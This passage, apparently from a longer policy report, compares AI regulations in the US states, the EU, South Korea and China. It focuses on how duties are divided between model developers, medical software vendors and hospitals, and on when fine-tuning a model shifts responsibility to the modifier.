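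New York cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours and tripled the penalty for repeat violations. Illinois kept both changes and added yearly audits, and the FRONTIER Act then borrowed the audits and added licensed verifiers. Illinois also lets a company comply by following a federal rule instead, but only if that rule includes equivalent independent audits. According to the Daily Herald, Governor Pritzker criticised Congress before signing the law for not passing similar legislation. The newspaper described the law as part of a state-driven push for a national framework.

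New York's experience also supports the opposite view. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final act replaced much of the original text with California's, dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier versions, and lowered the fines. California's weaker law gave New York's negotiators an existing text to settle on. The original act might not have survived those negotiations anyway, so it is hard to say how much California's example weakened the result. The change did remove one weakness. The original RAISE Act covered only models whose computing had cost more than $100 million, so models trained more cheaply could have fallen outside it.

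Preemption lets a weak federal law block stronger state laws. Without it, a state can improve on its neighbour's law, but after a federal override only Congress could raise the standard. An override makes more sense if the federal duties are at least as strict as the best state law and an agency can tighten them. The FRONTIER Act meets the first condition for the largest developers. It partly meets the second, because the department could strengthen the minimum contents of safety plans but could not extend the duties to smaller companies.

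Little of the evidence that state laws were meant to produce is available yet. California's emergency services office must begin publishing yearly summaries of incident reports on January 1, 2027. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. If Congress displaced these laws before the reports came out, it would have to rely mainly on the Commerce Department's summaries, the first of which the FRONTIER Act requires by January 1, 2028.

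## Rules that divide the duty between model and application companies

The American rules on frontier models don't apply to the medical software company or the hospital. The European Union's AI Act gives both of them duties, and it also binds many more model developers. It entered into force on August 1, 2024, and covers any company that places a model or an AI product on the EU market, including American developers.

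Lawmakers modelled the Act on European product-safety law, which regulates a product based on its use. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, they added separate rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations. The Act therefore has two sets of rules, one for models and one for the products and organisations that use them.

### What model developers owe

The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text of the main provision on models, gives four duties to every developer of a general-purpose model:

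- Keep technical documentation, including the results of the developer's own evaluations, and give it to regulators on request.
- Give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act.
- Have a policy for complying with copyright law.
- Publish a summary of the content used to train the model.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. This compute threshold is a thousandth of the American one. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk".

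Systemic risk is risk that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and could spread through the many products built on them. The Act presumes it for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a threshold the Commission is reviewing. A developer that reaches the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can argue that its model is less capable than expected for that amount of computation. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. There is no revenue test, so a well-funded laboratory with no sales would owe the full set of duties in Europe, although it escapes most duties under the American state laws.

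Developers of these models must test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Unlike the laws in California, New York and Illinois, these rules require developers to reduce risk as well as describe it. The fines are much larger, at up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue could be fined $300 million, or about eleven days' revenue.

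### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds the detail companies need to follow the duty to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", which is too general on its own. Thirteen independent experts drew up the code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), and signing is voluntary. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all model developers, and its safety and security chapter is for developers of models with systemic risk.

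The safety chapter takes a developer through these steps, as *Regulating AI Agents* describes them:

1. Identify the systemic risks the model could pose. Every developer must consider four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.
2. Test the model, including as part of a larger system that can use tools and act over many steps. Independent outside evaluators take part.
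3. Compare the results with risk tiers based on the model's abilities, leaving a safety margin for what the tests may have missed.
4. If the risk is unacceptable, restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.
5. Keep monitoring the model after release.

The duty to withhold an unacceptably risky model resembles the one in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. The main weakness is that the developer defines its own tiers and decides which risks are acceptable. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that this much discretion, along with industry's role in writing technical standards, could weaken the limits on AI companies. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on models, can challenge a developer's judgment, but it needs enough expert staff to do so.

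The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Meta refused to sign. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025).

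Meta still has to comply with the Act even though it refused to sign the Code. It has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying, while a signatory can point to the Code. Until August 2026, the AI Office was also lenient with signatories, treating those that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the Act, states that codes of practice have limited legal effect and that only formal European standards grant a "presumption of conformity". Under this presumption, regulators assume a company has obeyed the law unless somebody shows otherwise. *Regulating AI Agents* describes compliance with the Code as giving the same presumption, which overstates the legal value of signing it.

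Developers have had to follow the model rules since August 2, 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until a year later. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set covered safety testing, security and monitoring, and another went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training content. Some of these companies may have had only older models, for which the deadline is August 2027. Even so, many developers seem to have put off one of the simplest duties in the Act while nobody could fine them.

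### What application companies and deployers owe

The Act's other half applies mainly to "high-risk" AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it is used in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the courts. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that existing EU law covers and an outside body must approve, such as a medical device.

The company that sells a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, document how the system works, run a quality-management system and monitor the product after launch. It must also put the system through a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets the requirements. The Act requires the system to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure, and the instructions must state that level.

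Deployers have lighter duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. They must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that told doctors to check every summary but gave them no time would probably break this rule.

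### The medical chain under the Act

Whether any of this covers the medical software company depends on its product's purpose. Software that only turns speech into text may not be a medical device, but software whose summaries doctors use to choose a treatment is much more likely to be one. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the vast majority of medical devices that use AI need outside approval, which makes them high-risk. If the notes product is not a device, the software company and the hospital owe very little under the Act.

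Companies therefore have a reason to describe their products modestly. Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a disclaimer in the terms of service doesn't take a general-purpose system out of the high-risk category if the company's own materials show that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. A "for administrative use only" label would deserve similar suspicion on a notes product that its maker advertises for clinical decisions.

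The table assumes that the notes product is a high-risk medical device built on a model with systemic risk.

| | What it must do | What it must pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Document the model, follow copyright law, summarise the training content, test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | To the software company: the model's intended tasks, capabilities, limitations and technical requirements, plus whatever their written agreement specifies |
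| Medical software company | Manage risks, test accuracy, document the product, pass a conformity assessment, monitor the product in use | To the hospital: instructions, declared accuracy and the human oversight the product needs |
| Hospital | Follow the instructions, assign trained reviewers, monitor the product, keep logs, stop using it if it appears dangerous | To the software company and the regulator: warnings of risks and reports of serious incidents |

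The written agreement in the first row comes from Article 25 of the Act. The European Commission's *Article 25* gives the wording as amended in July 2026. A company that sells a high-risk system and the supplier of its model must agree in writing on the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the seller needs to comply. The amendments also allow regulators to issue fines for breaches of this duty.

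When a company turns somebody else's finished system, such as a general chatbot, into a high-risk product, a separate rule requires the original supplier to provide documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. The supplier owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may convert its system to a high-risk use. Many suppliers could therefore avoid the duty with a sentence in their terms. Some customers would ignore that sentence and then have to assess their product without a right to the supplier's help.

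Information moves down this chain more reliably than up it. If a doctor notices that the product keeps recording the wrong drug, and the hospital has reason to think normal use is dangerous, the hospital must suspend the product and tell the software company and the regulator. None of the articles on models, suppliers or deployers expressly requires the software company to tell the model developer, although the two companies' written agreement could. If the fault lies in the base model, other companies' products built on it may keep making the same mistake.

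The hospital's duty to suspend the product when it reports a risk may also make a busy hospital slow to conclude that there is a risk.

### Two halves on different dates

The duties on high-risk products were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus postponed both. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the first deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Legislators delayed the duties because technical standards and national regulators were not ready, so companies would have faced high costs without knowing exactly how to comply.

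| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties on developers of new general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The AI Office's power to enforce those duties |
| August 2, 2027 | Duties on developers of models released before August 2025 |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties on high-risk systems in the listed areas |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties on high-risk systems in regulated products, including medical devices |

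The model developer's duties therefore start three years before those of the medical software company and the hospital. In the meantime, the software company must still meet the EU's medical device rules, but the Act's requirements on accuracy, monitoring and human oversight will not apply to it until August 2028.

The delay also postpones the written agreement that Article 25 requires on what the developer must hand over. The developer already has a duty to inform companies that build on its model, but the agreement becomes compulsory for medical products only in 2028. Until then, a software company that wants test results or access for its own checks has to negotiate for them.

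Products already on the market get further relief. A high-risk system on sale before the new rules start to apply to it is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The Omnibus explains that one unit lawfully sold before that date is enough to protect later units of the same type and model. A notes product launched in July 2028 could therefore stay on sale for years without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030.

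This gives companies a reason to launch early and then change little. Elation Health moved its summaries to another developer's model within weeks. If a European regulator counted such a switch as a significant design change, a vendor might keep an older and less accurate model to avoid a conformity assessment. Most vendors could not do so for long, because developers retire old models from their APIs, but a vendor running an open-weight model on its own machines could keep using it.

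### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act also gives duties to companies at both levels, and these took effect together on January 22, 2026. Most of them fall on "AI business operators", a term that covers both companies that develop AI and those that offer products or services built on it. Operators must tell users in advance when a product relies on generative or "high-impact" AI. Operators of high-impact AI, which includes AI in medical devices, must also have a risk-management plan, protect users, provide for human oversight and keep records. A hospital that only uses a finished product counts as a user and has none of these duties.

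The act's general safety duty applies to systems trained with more than a set amount of compute. The government put the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same as in the American state laws and ten times the EU's figure. Operators of systems above it must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life and report the results to the science ministry.

The act's penalties are much weaker than Europe's. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any for at least the first year. A company that neglects its risk management is fined only if it also disobeys an order to correct the problem. The act also gives the developer and the software company much the same duties for high-impact AI, so each may expect the other to do the work. Europe lists each company's duties separately, which makes it easier to see who has failed.

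### Duplicated work and gaps

In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the trade association MedTech Europe objected that the Omnibus left medical devices subject to both the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements and the device rules. It had wanted a single route, with the AI requirements built into device law. Makers of industrial machinery got an arrangement of that kind.

Legislators reply that the two sets of rules cover different risks. Device law deals with medical products in general, while the AI Act addresses problems such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and poor accuracy. A company may combine the paperwork by assessing the AI risks within its existing risk and quality systems. By August 2027, the Commission must also identify cases where device law or similar rules already give equal protection, and limit the Act's requirements there. How much duplication this removes will depend on how broadly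 the Commission interprets "equal".

This complaint is about two laws binding one company, so it isn't really an argument against dividing duties between companies. A developer's test of whether its model helps with biological weapons overlaps very little with a software company's test of whether its product invents drug names. Some duplication is also useful, since a second check can catch what the first one missed.

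The more serious worry is that dividing the duty leaves gaps. Suppliers can't disclose risks they haven't noticed, and *Regulating AI Agents* argues that requiring them to disclose information may not be enough when responsibility is spread across so many organisations. Reed and colleagues call this problem accountability fragmentation.

Giving the whole duty to one company would not close these gaps. Reed and colleagues argue that it would make that company answer for things it can neither know nor control. They would keep the organisation that uses the AI mainly responsible, but have regulators also hold suppliers to account according to their knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. The Act's handover duties go some way towards this. But the Act still fixes roles in advance, so a developer that learns by chance of a fault in its customers' medical products has no specific duty to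 warn the hospitals that use them.

Dividing supervision between regulators creates another gap. The AI Office supervises the model developer, while national authorities supervise most application companies and deployers. A national authority investigating a wrong drug name can ask the AI Office to obtain the developer's documents, but this adds a step and depends on the AI Office having time. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that critics in Europe already object to the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

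### Floors for different risks

In the two-company game of Laufer and colleagues, safety floors on both companies can make the product safer and increase both companies' profits. The AI Act also binds both companies, but their main duties concern different kinds of safety. The developer has to reduce systemic risks such as weapons and loss of control, while the software company has to make accurate summaries. For medical accuracy, the developer's only general duties are to document its model and share information, and neither duty sets a minimum level of accuracy.

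For the next two years, the Act sets no minimum standard for either company on the accuracy of medical notes. From August 2028, it will set one for the software company but not for the developer. In the game, this arrangement can backfire.

A high floor on the software company alone does make the product safer, but it divides the work badly. With every cost and revenue figure set to 1 and an even revenue share, the game gives these results for a floor of 0.80:

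| Rule | Developer supplies | Software company adds | Developer's profit | Software company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 for the product | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 0.80 for the product and 0.40 for the model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The product is equally safe in both rows. When the model must also meet a minimum standard, the safety work costs the two companies about a quarter less in total, and the software company makes a profit. The developer does better without that standard, so it has a reason to resist any accuracy requirement on its model.

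It is still unknown how high the Act's floor for medical software will be. Technical standards will largely determine what "appropriate" accuracy means in practice, and their delay forced the postponement. If a standards committee wrote down what ordinary vendors already achieve, the floor would be near the market level, where neither economic model predicts much benefit. The choice of measure also matters, because error rates for notes products depend heavily on how strict the reviewers are, and a vendor that chose its own measure could declare almost any accuracy it liked.

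The duty to share information may do more than it appears to, because customers often can't see how much safety work a developer has done. Depending on what it contains, documentation could let a software company compare models and pay more for the safer one, which is the incentive that prevents backfiring in Tsoy's model. Regulators can ask for the developer's evaluation results, but the items the Commission lists for application companies are mostly technical specifications and facts about training data. A developer could supply all of them without telling a medical software company how often the model invents a diagnosis.

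The written agreement could be the closest thing the developer has to a minimum accuracy requirement. Article 25 covers "capabilities" as well as information, so a software company could ask for a stated error rate on medical text. If the developer agreed, it would break the contract by later letting the model do worse. But large developers usually sell on standard terms, which a small software company has little power to change. The Act allows the AI Office to publish template contract terms for high-risk systems, but companies will not have to use them.

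## Proposals that put the duty on those who apply the model

European law places duties on both model developers and the organisations that use their models. Some American officials and investors would regulate only how people use models, not how developers build them. If a bank's AI product turned down borrowers because of their race, the bank would be liable under civil rights law, as it would if a loan officer had done the same. The model's developer would have no special duty. Andrew Ng argued for this approach in the 2024 dispute over SB 1047, and the White House has since adopted much of it.

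### Who holds this position now

Investors in AI companies have made the fullest argument for regulating how AI is used. Writing for Andreessen Horowitz, Perault (2025) argues in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that legislators have traditionally regulated browsers and websites but not the underlying technical protocols, such as those that carry web pages and email. If someone attacks another person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and doesn't dictate how to make hammers. Perault argues that most harmful uses of AI are already illegal, and that prosecutors may need technical training more than new laws.

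By December 2025 Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) had accepted a few duties for developers. *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* starts by proposing to punish harmful uses. It would let states police those uses while Congress took the lead on regulating development. But it also suggests that a federal technical office could test models for dangerous abilities, and that developers of the more powerful models could publish a short list of "AI model facts": who built the model, its release date, the period its training data covers, its intended uses, its languages and its licence terms. A medical software company could not learn from this list how often the model invents a diagnosis.

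The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, is a set of recommendations to Congress and binds nobody. It would let states keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, but would place three limits on them:

- States could not regulate AI development.
- They could not penalise developers for "a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models".
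- They could not "unduly burden" people who use AI for something that would be lawful without it.

The framework does not recommend a federal safety standard for model development to replace the state laws it would displace. It opposes any new federal rulemaking body for AI and relies on each industry's existing regulators and on industry-led standards. Its firmest demands on AI companies concern children. Services that minors are likely to use would need features that reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm.

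The third limit could also weaken rules on uses. Summarising a patient's notes is lawful without AI, so a vendor could argue that a state unduly burdens this activity by requiring clinical tests of AI summaries.

The White House proposal would limit state penalties on developers for other people's unlawful conduct. Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* compares this limit with Section 230, the immunity clause for online platforms, though the comparison is inexact. The law firm Alston & Bird finds the limit's reach unclear. The limit would plainly protect a developer whose model helped a fraudster. But if a doctor carelessly relied on a model's false summary, the developer might argue that the doctor's negligence was the unlawful conduct, even though the model made the error.

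### The case for regulating uses

The best argument for putting the duty on those who apply a model is that they know things its developer can't. Laufer accepts in Fast Company Middle East that application companies best understand how customers use a product and may be well placed to deal with the risks of their own industry.

Discrimination is a good example. Curl and Rozenshtein report that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible. An employer might want equally qualified men and women to have the same chance of an interview, while a lender might want its risk scores to mean the same thing for both groups. A developer that doesn't know who will use its model can't choose a definition for them.

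Harms also differ by use. Laufer and colleagues point out in their preprint that many worries about a chatbot for medical screening don't apply to a grammar checker built on similar technology. But they add that some faults, such as stereotypes in generated text, appear in many products, which is a reason to correct them in the model.

Perault's other main concern is small companies. A large developer can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to comply with complicated rules, but a startup can't, so rules on development may leave customers with fewer models to choose from. This argument is weaker against the laws in California, New York and Illinois, which reserve most duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. It also leaves out the startups that build products on other companies' models, and these probably far outnumber the ones that train their own. Laufer and colleagues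 warn that putting every safety requirement on application companies could burden the "little guy" and slow adoption.

In *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, a16z also claims that uncertainty about regulation already discourages companies from releasing open models and pushes researchers towards Chinese ones. The concern about development rules is more convincing for open models, because a developer would struggle to prevent misuse of weights it had already published.

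Tsoy's economic model gives this position some support, because the developer in the model does safety work even though it bears no direct cost from accidents. Pressure on application companies reaches the developer through the fees they pay, even if no law names the developer.

The hammer comparison works better for misuse than for defects. If a hammer's head flies off in ordinary use, the injured person can sue the manufacturer. A wrong drug name in a medical summary resembles the loose head, because nobody set out to misuse the product. Punishing wrongdoers does little to prevent this kind of error.

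### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act on June 12, 2025. The bill is separate from New York's RAISE Act. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) describes the RISE Act as the first stand-alone bill to combine a conditional shield from lawsuits with transparency rules for AI developers.

The text, U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), applies when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses an AI product to serve a client. The product's developer would be immune from civil lawsuits over its errors if it did the following:

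1. Before release, it publishes a model card and a model specification. The card describes the sources of training data, test methods, performance and limitations. The specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including any hidden ones and the guidance given to people who rated its answers during training.
2. It gives professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations, the ways it fails and its appropriate uses.
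3. It updates these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new kind of failure.

The developer could redact trade secrets only if they had nothing to do with safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. The shield would override claims under state law, except in cases of recklessness or wilful misconduct, and clients could still sue for fraud.

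In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025), the senator says that the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity" and that it requires developers to disclose their specifications. The first claim is fair, but the second is too strong, because a developer that published nothing would break no rule and would just remain open to lawsuits.

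The bill defines "developer" to include any company that trains or modifies an AI product or sells it under its own name. Both the medical software company and the company that trained its model could therefore claim the shield. Stanford, which built its own tool for summarising charts, might qualify too. Lummis says professionals would still have a duty to check the output and take responsibility for their advice. The bill leaves this to existing professional rules and adds no duty of its own.

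Suppose that on March 1 the medical software company discovers that its product sometimes confuses two drugs. It has until March 31 to publish a warning. If it does, it keeps the shield, and the bill doesn't require it to fix the fault. Selling the product unchanged might be reckless, but the published warning would help the company argue that it wasn't. If the company misses the deadline, it loses the shield only for later harm that its failure to warn caused.

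An injured patient would usually have to sue the doctor or the hospital. The bill's findings justify this on the grounds that professionals already have to understand their tools and need clear information to do so. Better documentation would help a hospital choose a product, but a doctor couldn't use it to find which of the day's 30 summaries contains an error, and checking every one against the recording would take up much of the time the product saves. The American Medical Association's principle, which assigns accountability according to control and the ability to prevent harm, would leave more responsibility with the two companies.

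The bill is also unclear about whether either company's documents would protect the other. The guidance for people who rated the base model's answers belongs to the model developer, and the medical software company may never have seen it. If the bill counts that guidance as part of the finished product's specification, the software company would need a developer willing to publish it, which could favour more open developers.

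### Colorado's act and its replacement

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act in May 2024 despite expressing "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). The act covered "high-risk" AI systems, those that help make important decisions about people, and required both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

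Deployers also had to run risk management programmes, assess their systems' impact every year and report discrimination to the state's attorney general. Developers had to give deployers documentation and keep a public inventory of uses. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, developers had 90 days to disclose a risk of discrimination after discovering it.

These duties never took effect. After attempts to amend the act failed in 2025, legislators moved its start to June 30, 2026. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27, 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026), and on May 14 Polis signed a law replacing the act (Byte Back, 2026). The new law starts on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026).

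The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, drops the duty of reasonable care for both groups. It covers technology that materially influences decisions about a person's access to things like jobs, loans, housing and health care. For example, a software company might use a general-purpose model to build a product that ranks job applicants, and an employer might buy it.

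- The software company, which the law calls the "developer", must tell the employer about the product's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data, and explain how to monitor it and review its output. It must also give notice of material updates.
- The employer must tell applicants that it uses the product. If it rejects someone, it has 30 days to explain the AI's role in plain language. The applicant can then correct false personal data and, where "commercially reasonable", ask for a human review by someone who has the authority to overrule the AI.
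- The company that trained the model owes these duties only if it offered or designed the model for such decisions. The law exempts the maker of a component that a customer built into the product without the maker's knowledge. It also exempts general chatbots if nobody markets them for these decisions and their terms of use forbid it.

A model developer can therefore stay outside the law largely by choosing its marketing and terms carefully, much as a supplier can under one of the EU's rules on converted systems.

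The new law still holds the software company responsible for its own share of unlawful discrimination. Courts must divide fault between developers and deployers according to what each did, and contract terms that make one pay for the other's discrimination are void. But the software company has no liability under this section of the law if the employer used the product in a way the company had not intended or marketed.

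Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure and review duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation (ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). If a violation can be corrected, the company usually gets 60 days to do so first. That may suit an honest mistake, but it also lets a company put off fixing a violation until the state notices it.

The law covers health care but exempts most of the organisations and products involved. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) describes exceptions for organisations under the federal health privacy law HIPAA, for their contractors, and for medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration oversees. The law also excludes AI used to summarise information for human review, provided it produces no score or recommendation that influences the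 decision. It sets no accuracy standard for summaries. A hospital must tell patients in general terms that it uses advanced technology, and must explain more if AI helps to decide who gets financial assistance.

### China's measures

China's rules on generative AI have applied since August 15, 2023. The translated text, AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), binds "providers", meaning anyone who uses generative AI to offer services to the public in mainland China, including through an API. This covers a company that builds a public chatbot on somebody else's model, but not one that develops a model without offering it to the public.

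Under Article 9, a provider is responsible as the producer of the content its service generates. This is close to the reverse of Section 230, since the provider is responsible for a chatbot's statement much as if it had written it. An earlier draft would also have made providers ask users to register their real identities, but the final version dropped this, according to the Library of Congress (2023).

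A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through measures such as further training, and report to the authorities. Services that could sway public opinion must also pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the government. Violations can lead to warnings, orders to correct the problem or suspension of the service, on top of penalties under other laws.

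Many of the firmest rules protect the state. They ban content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, along with violent and obscene material. The measures also ban false and harmful information, but in general they require only "effective measures" to improve accuracy.

Two of the duties could put pressure on developers that don't serve the public themselves. Providers must use only models from lawful sources, so an application company has to check its supplier. An application company that uses a closed model through an API may be unable to retrain it without the developer's help, so it would have reason to choose a developer that corrects faults quickly.

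These rules cover a public chatbot that a patient asks about symptoms. They probably do not cover software that only a hospital's doctors use to summarise notes, because the public has no access to it.

### How strict the rules are

The two-company game's warning about weak downstream floors applies only to designs that set a floor, and most of these don't.

| Design | Safety floor | What the model developer owes |
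|---|---|---|
| White House framework | None for AI in general; existing regulators may set their own | No new safety duty |
| RISE Act | None | Nothing, but it must publish documents to earn the shield |
| Colorado, 2024 act (never in force) | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | The same care, if it developed a high-risk system |
| Colorado, 2026 act | None beyond existing discrimination law | Documentation, if it offers or designs its model for covered decisions |
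| China's measures | Firm on banned content, vague on accuracy | All the duties if it serves the public itself, otherwise none |

The main risk of the RISE Act is that it could reduce the safety the market supplies. Suppose, as an extreme case, that fear of lawsuits provides half of the companies' reward for safety and the shield removes that half. In the basic two-company game, halving the revenue from safety cuts the product's safety from 0.50 to 0.25. In the worked case from Tsoy's model, halving the cost of accidents lowers the application companies' target from 10 to 7.1 and makes accidents about 41% more frequent. The whole cut comes from the application companies, since the developer's contribution stays the same.

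The real effect would probably be smaller. The companies would still lose customers after serious errors, and the bill's documents could help hospitals avoid unsafe products. Hospitals that had to compensate patients would also have a stronger reason to demand safer products, if they could tell which were safer. Neither economic model includes a professional who checks the output, so neither shows whether doctors would make up the difference.

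Colorado's 2024 act set a standard of "reasonable care", but only for discrimination. If courts had judged reasonable care by what ordinary companies do, the floor would have been close to the market level, where the two-company game predicts trouble. But in the hiring example, the software company and the employer would both have had to meet the standard, which resembles the joint floors that work best in the game. The company that trained the model might still have cut back. The 2026 act replaces this standard with requirements for information and human review, which do more to help a rejected applicant than to make the product fairer. Discrimination law still applies, and the ban on shifting liability gives the software company a reason to test its own product.

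China's ban on certain content probably requires far more than the market would supply, so neither model predicts that developers will do less because of it. The accuracy requirement, "effective measures", is too vague to serve as a minimum standard unless officials define it.

A legislature could therefore put the whole duty on application companies without making products less safe, if it set a demanding standard. But those who advocate this approach mostly want light rules. The White House asks for a "minimally burdensome national standard". A demanding standard would fall hardest on the companies that Andreessen Horowitz wants to protect. In the two-company game, a strict minimum safety standard for the application company took all of its profit.

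## Who is responsible after a model is modified or published

Most of the rules described so far assign duties according to what a company did when it released a model or product, but other companies can change the model afterwards. If the medical software company fine-tunes a general-purpose model on its customers' notes, doctors use a version the developer never tested. The drafters of a law have to decide whether the developer stays responsible for that version or the duty moves to the company that changed it.

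If a developer stays responsible after others modify its model, it has to answer for work it may know nothing about. But if every small change made the modifier responsible, thousands of companies would have to follow rules written for the largest laboratories. European officials have compromised by shifting the duty only when a change is large enough, while American states mostly leave it with the original developer.

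### Where the duty changes hands

The AI Act does not specify when a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider, the EU's term for the developer. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, this happens only when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that trained the original model. It chose a fraction because training a larger model on the same data takes more computation, so modifications of larger models would cross a fixed threshold more easily.

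A modifier that doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it uses a fallback threshold. The threshold is a third of 10^25 operations (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) for other general-purpose models. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the European Commission will base its enforcement on them.

A modifier that passes the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modifier also takes on the extra duties for such models. The Commission's reason is that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a large change will affect the risks.

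Article 25 of the Act has a different test for high-risk products, which does not depend on computation. According to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, from the legal newsletter datalawgy, a company can become the provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Whether a modification is substantial depends largely on whether the original seller foresaw it in the conformity assessment.

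California's SB 53 keeps the duty with the developer. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a frontier developer must publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of its model. A large developer's safety plan must explain how the company decides which modifications are substantial, so the developer sets its own standard. Another company that alters the model has no duties under the law unless it has used more than 10^26 operations. New York's amended RAISE Act also requires reports on substantially modified versions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

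### A fine-tuning run in numbers

The Commission's guidelines include a formula for estimating the computation that many language models need:

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the model's learned numbers, and tokens count again each time the model trains on the same text. For a model with 100 billion parameters trained with just over 10^25 operations, the formula implies about 17 trillion tokens of training text.

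The medical software company trains the model on 50,000 consultations of 4,000 tokens each, going through them five times. That is 1 billion tokens, or 6 × 10^20 operations. A third of the original computation is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, more than 5,000 times as much, so the company would need about 280 million consultations to reach it.

The table compares this run with three larger ones on the same model.

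| Tokens used in the modification | Operations | Provider of the model under the EU guidelines? | Frontier developer in California? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion (the medical software company) | 6 × 10^20 | No | No |
| 1 trillion | 6 × 10^23 | No | No |
| 6 trillion | 3.6 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| 170 trillion | 1.02 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The last run uses ten times the computation of the original training, so few people would call it a modification. The Californian threshold will almost never apply to a company that adapts somebody else's model. SB 1047 had a lower threshold for fine-tuning.

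The EU's fallback figures can put a company that modifies a model at a disadvantage if the developer keeps its training compute secret. Suppose a developer used 9 × 10^24 operations, just too few for its model to count as having systemic risk, and published no figure. A company that knew the number could use up to 3 × 10^24 operations to modify the model without becoming a provider. A company that could neither find out nor estimate the number would become a provider at about 3.3 × 10^22 operations, roughly one-ninetieth as many.

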